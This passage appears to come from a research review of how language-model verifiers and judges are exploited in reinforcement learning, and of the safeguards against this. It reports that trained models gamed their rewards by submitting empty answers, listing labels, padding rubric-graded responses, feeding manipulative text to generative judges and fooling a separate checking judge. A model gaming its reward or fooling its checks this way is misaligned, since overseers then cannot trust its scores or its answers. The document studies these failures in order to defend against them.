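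About 99% or more of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were right. But on answers from the strongest model, the simplest of three verifiers rejected 14% of the correct answers and Math-Verify rejected about 7%. One rejected answer was "45°" where the reference was π/4. Math-Verify rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, probably because strong models solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, the three verifiers rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

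The researchers then added a language model to recheck answers that Math-Verify rejected. They also fine-tuned a small model for this job. On the rechecked answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the small model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

Training Qwen2.5-7B against these verifiers gave a different picture. The table shows the best result from each run.

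| Verifier used in training | Mathematics, first training set | Mathematics, second training set | GPQA-Diamond, after general science training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Math-Verify, then another group's trained verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Math-Verify, then the newly fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

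On the first training set, the small verifier model did better before fine-tuning, with a result of 57.3%. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's grades for the model being trained fell steeply. That model had learned to submit text with no answer in it, which the verifier accepted. On general science, the reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 200 steps, and the best result was slightly below the untrained model's.

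Huang and colleagues next tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers. Generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before their verdict, often accepted them. For six representative kinds, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 11% to 35% of the answers, and one small mathematics model accepted up to 78%. Two xVerify models, which are discriminative verifiers and return only a verdict, accepted at most 1.1%. Model size was a less reliable safeguard than verifier type. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3%, but its mathematics version accepted up to 38%.

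In a training run with one of the xVerify models, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend verifiers that return only a verdict, arguing that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more to influence. That is plausible, but the verifiers also differed in their training data, and the evidence from training comes from one run. The other group's verifier writes out its reasoning too and accepted up to 29% of the manipulative answers, yet the model trained with it didn't exploit this weakness. That group suggests that a stronger model might find weaknesses theirs missed, so one run without exploitation doesn't prove a verifier safe.

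### When the answer is an explanation

Rule-based verifiers are hard to exploit because they accept few wrong answers. For qualitative problems, similar rules exist mainly for fixed labels and sets of outcomes, and they don't check the reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how often different verifiers rated the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. A verifier that checked only the final decision did so 50.4% of the time, about chance, because good and bad explanations contained the same correct answer. Another verifier, which couldn't detect padding, rated the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time. In training, that verifier gave nearly perfect rewards while true quality lagged behind.

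*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar shortcut in tasks that ask for a general rule behind labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right labels, and models learned in training to list the labels instead of stating a rule. Also testing the answer on versions of the task with the same logical structure removed the shortcut. Someone building a verifier for the tank problem could likewise apply a model's stated rule to other tanks with different valves open.

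Grading most explanations requires a rubric and a judge, and a model can exploit both with fluent text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They used either a weak or a strong judge for the rewards, and kept a panel of three frontier models for evaluation only. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

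| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When the judge wrongly gave credit, it had treated a partly met criterion as fully met, assumed something the response hadn't stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Each error accounted for about a third of the cases.

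A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it graded without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, which may explain why responses became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and they ran each training condition only once.

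Tkachenko and colleagues got a more positive result when they trained Qwen3.5-9B with their generated rubrics on 1,204 medical questions and tested it on 500 others. Under doctors' rubrics, the trained model scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than one trained with the best rival rubrics. The advantage over the rival held when two other models did the grading. But every grader used a rubric, so some of the gain could come from the same padding.

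Developers have more to reward in a physics solution than in prose. Yang and colleagues, who built tests based on physical laws for textbook problems, reward a model for stating the correct physical premises and for producing a solution that still behaves correctly when an input changes. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) combines a reward for the right final answer with a judge's scores for setting up the problem and carrying out the calculation. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares rewards for correct answers with a judge's scores for choosing the right principle, using consistent units and reasoning well. Fluent text is probably less likely to pass a test with a changed input than to earn a high score for good reasoning.

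### Safeguards

The training record doesn't always reveal when a verifier has accepted wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a case where every accepted answer is right with one where some are wrong. The same verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same record, and no analysis of that record can tell the cases apart. Detecting the errors requires other information about which answers are correct.

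A second verifier that plays no part in training, such as GPT-4o in the study by Huang and colleagues, can reveal errors peculiar to the training verifier, but not errors that both make. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against one judge and also learned to fool the separate judge meant to check it. Using the second verifier to choose the best version of a model can also favour versions that exploit the verifier's errors, so the final evaluation needs another check.

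Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs fewer resources. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores in all four main runs. Moya and colleagues' argument implies that such a signal can't guarantee that a model's answers are right, but the signal could show when to check them more closely.

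**Regular human audits of accepted answers** directly provide the information that the verifier misses. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a tempting wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. When they supplied the true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used those labels to discourage errors, the share of correct answers reached 95.2%.

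This would be harder in a real project. The experiment had one known shortcut and perfect labels, and a quarter of all accepted answers is far more than people could usually read. A small audit can still find a common exploit, but if 1% of accepted answers use a new one, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Auditors should therefore also look at answers that passed only after many attempts, and at answers that two verifiers disagree on.

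Fixing the weaknesses that an audit finds helps, but others may remain. In one case in Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining a judge on known exploits cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other exploits that worked 9% to 31% of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead grades the answers to each question on a random selection of its criteria. This makes a fixed template less effective, but it can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria cover.

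A verifier can abstain when it can't test a claim, but the developer still has to decide how to reward the answer. If an abstention counts as a pass, the model can learn to write untestable answers, and if it counts as a failure, the model loses credit for correct answers that are hard to check. Leaving out of training the answers on which the verifier abstains avoids both errors, but teaches the model nothing about the cases that are hardest to check. The developer should at least track how often the verifier abstains, since a rising rate may mean that the model is avoiding the check.

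Combining a law check with a test of accuracy catches more wrong answers than either alone. The law check is not enough by itself, because models given its feedback often moved to wrong values that the law allows. Suppose the accuracy test accepts 10% of wrong answers and the law check accepts 30%. If their errors are unrelated, requiring answers to pass both lets through only 3% of wrong ones. Requiring both also rejects more correct answers. If each check rejects 5% of them, the combination rejects almost 10%. Training also tends to make the errors less independent, because it rewards wrong answers that pass both checks. Adding the two scores is riskier than requiring both passes, because a model can then earn part of the reward from the easier check.

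**A penalty for vague claims** applies to answers such as "the level will respond to the balance of flows", which is true of the tank but doesn't answer the question. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a vague one and $-c$ for a wrong one. A specific answer then has a higher expected score than a vague one only if its probability of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% when $c = 1$. With $c = 0$ any guess is worth making, and if $c$ is very large the model may learn to stay vague. A justified "undetermined" isn't vague and should earn the full point.
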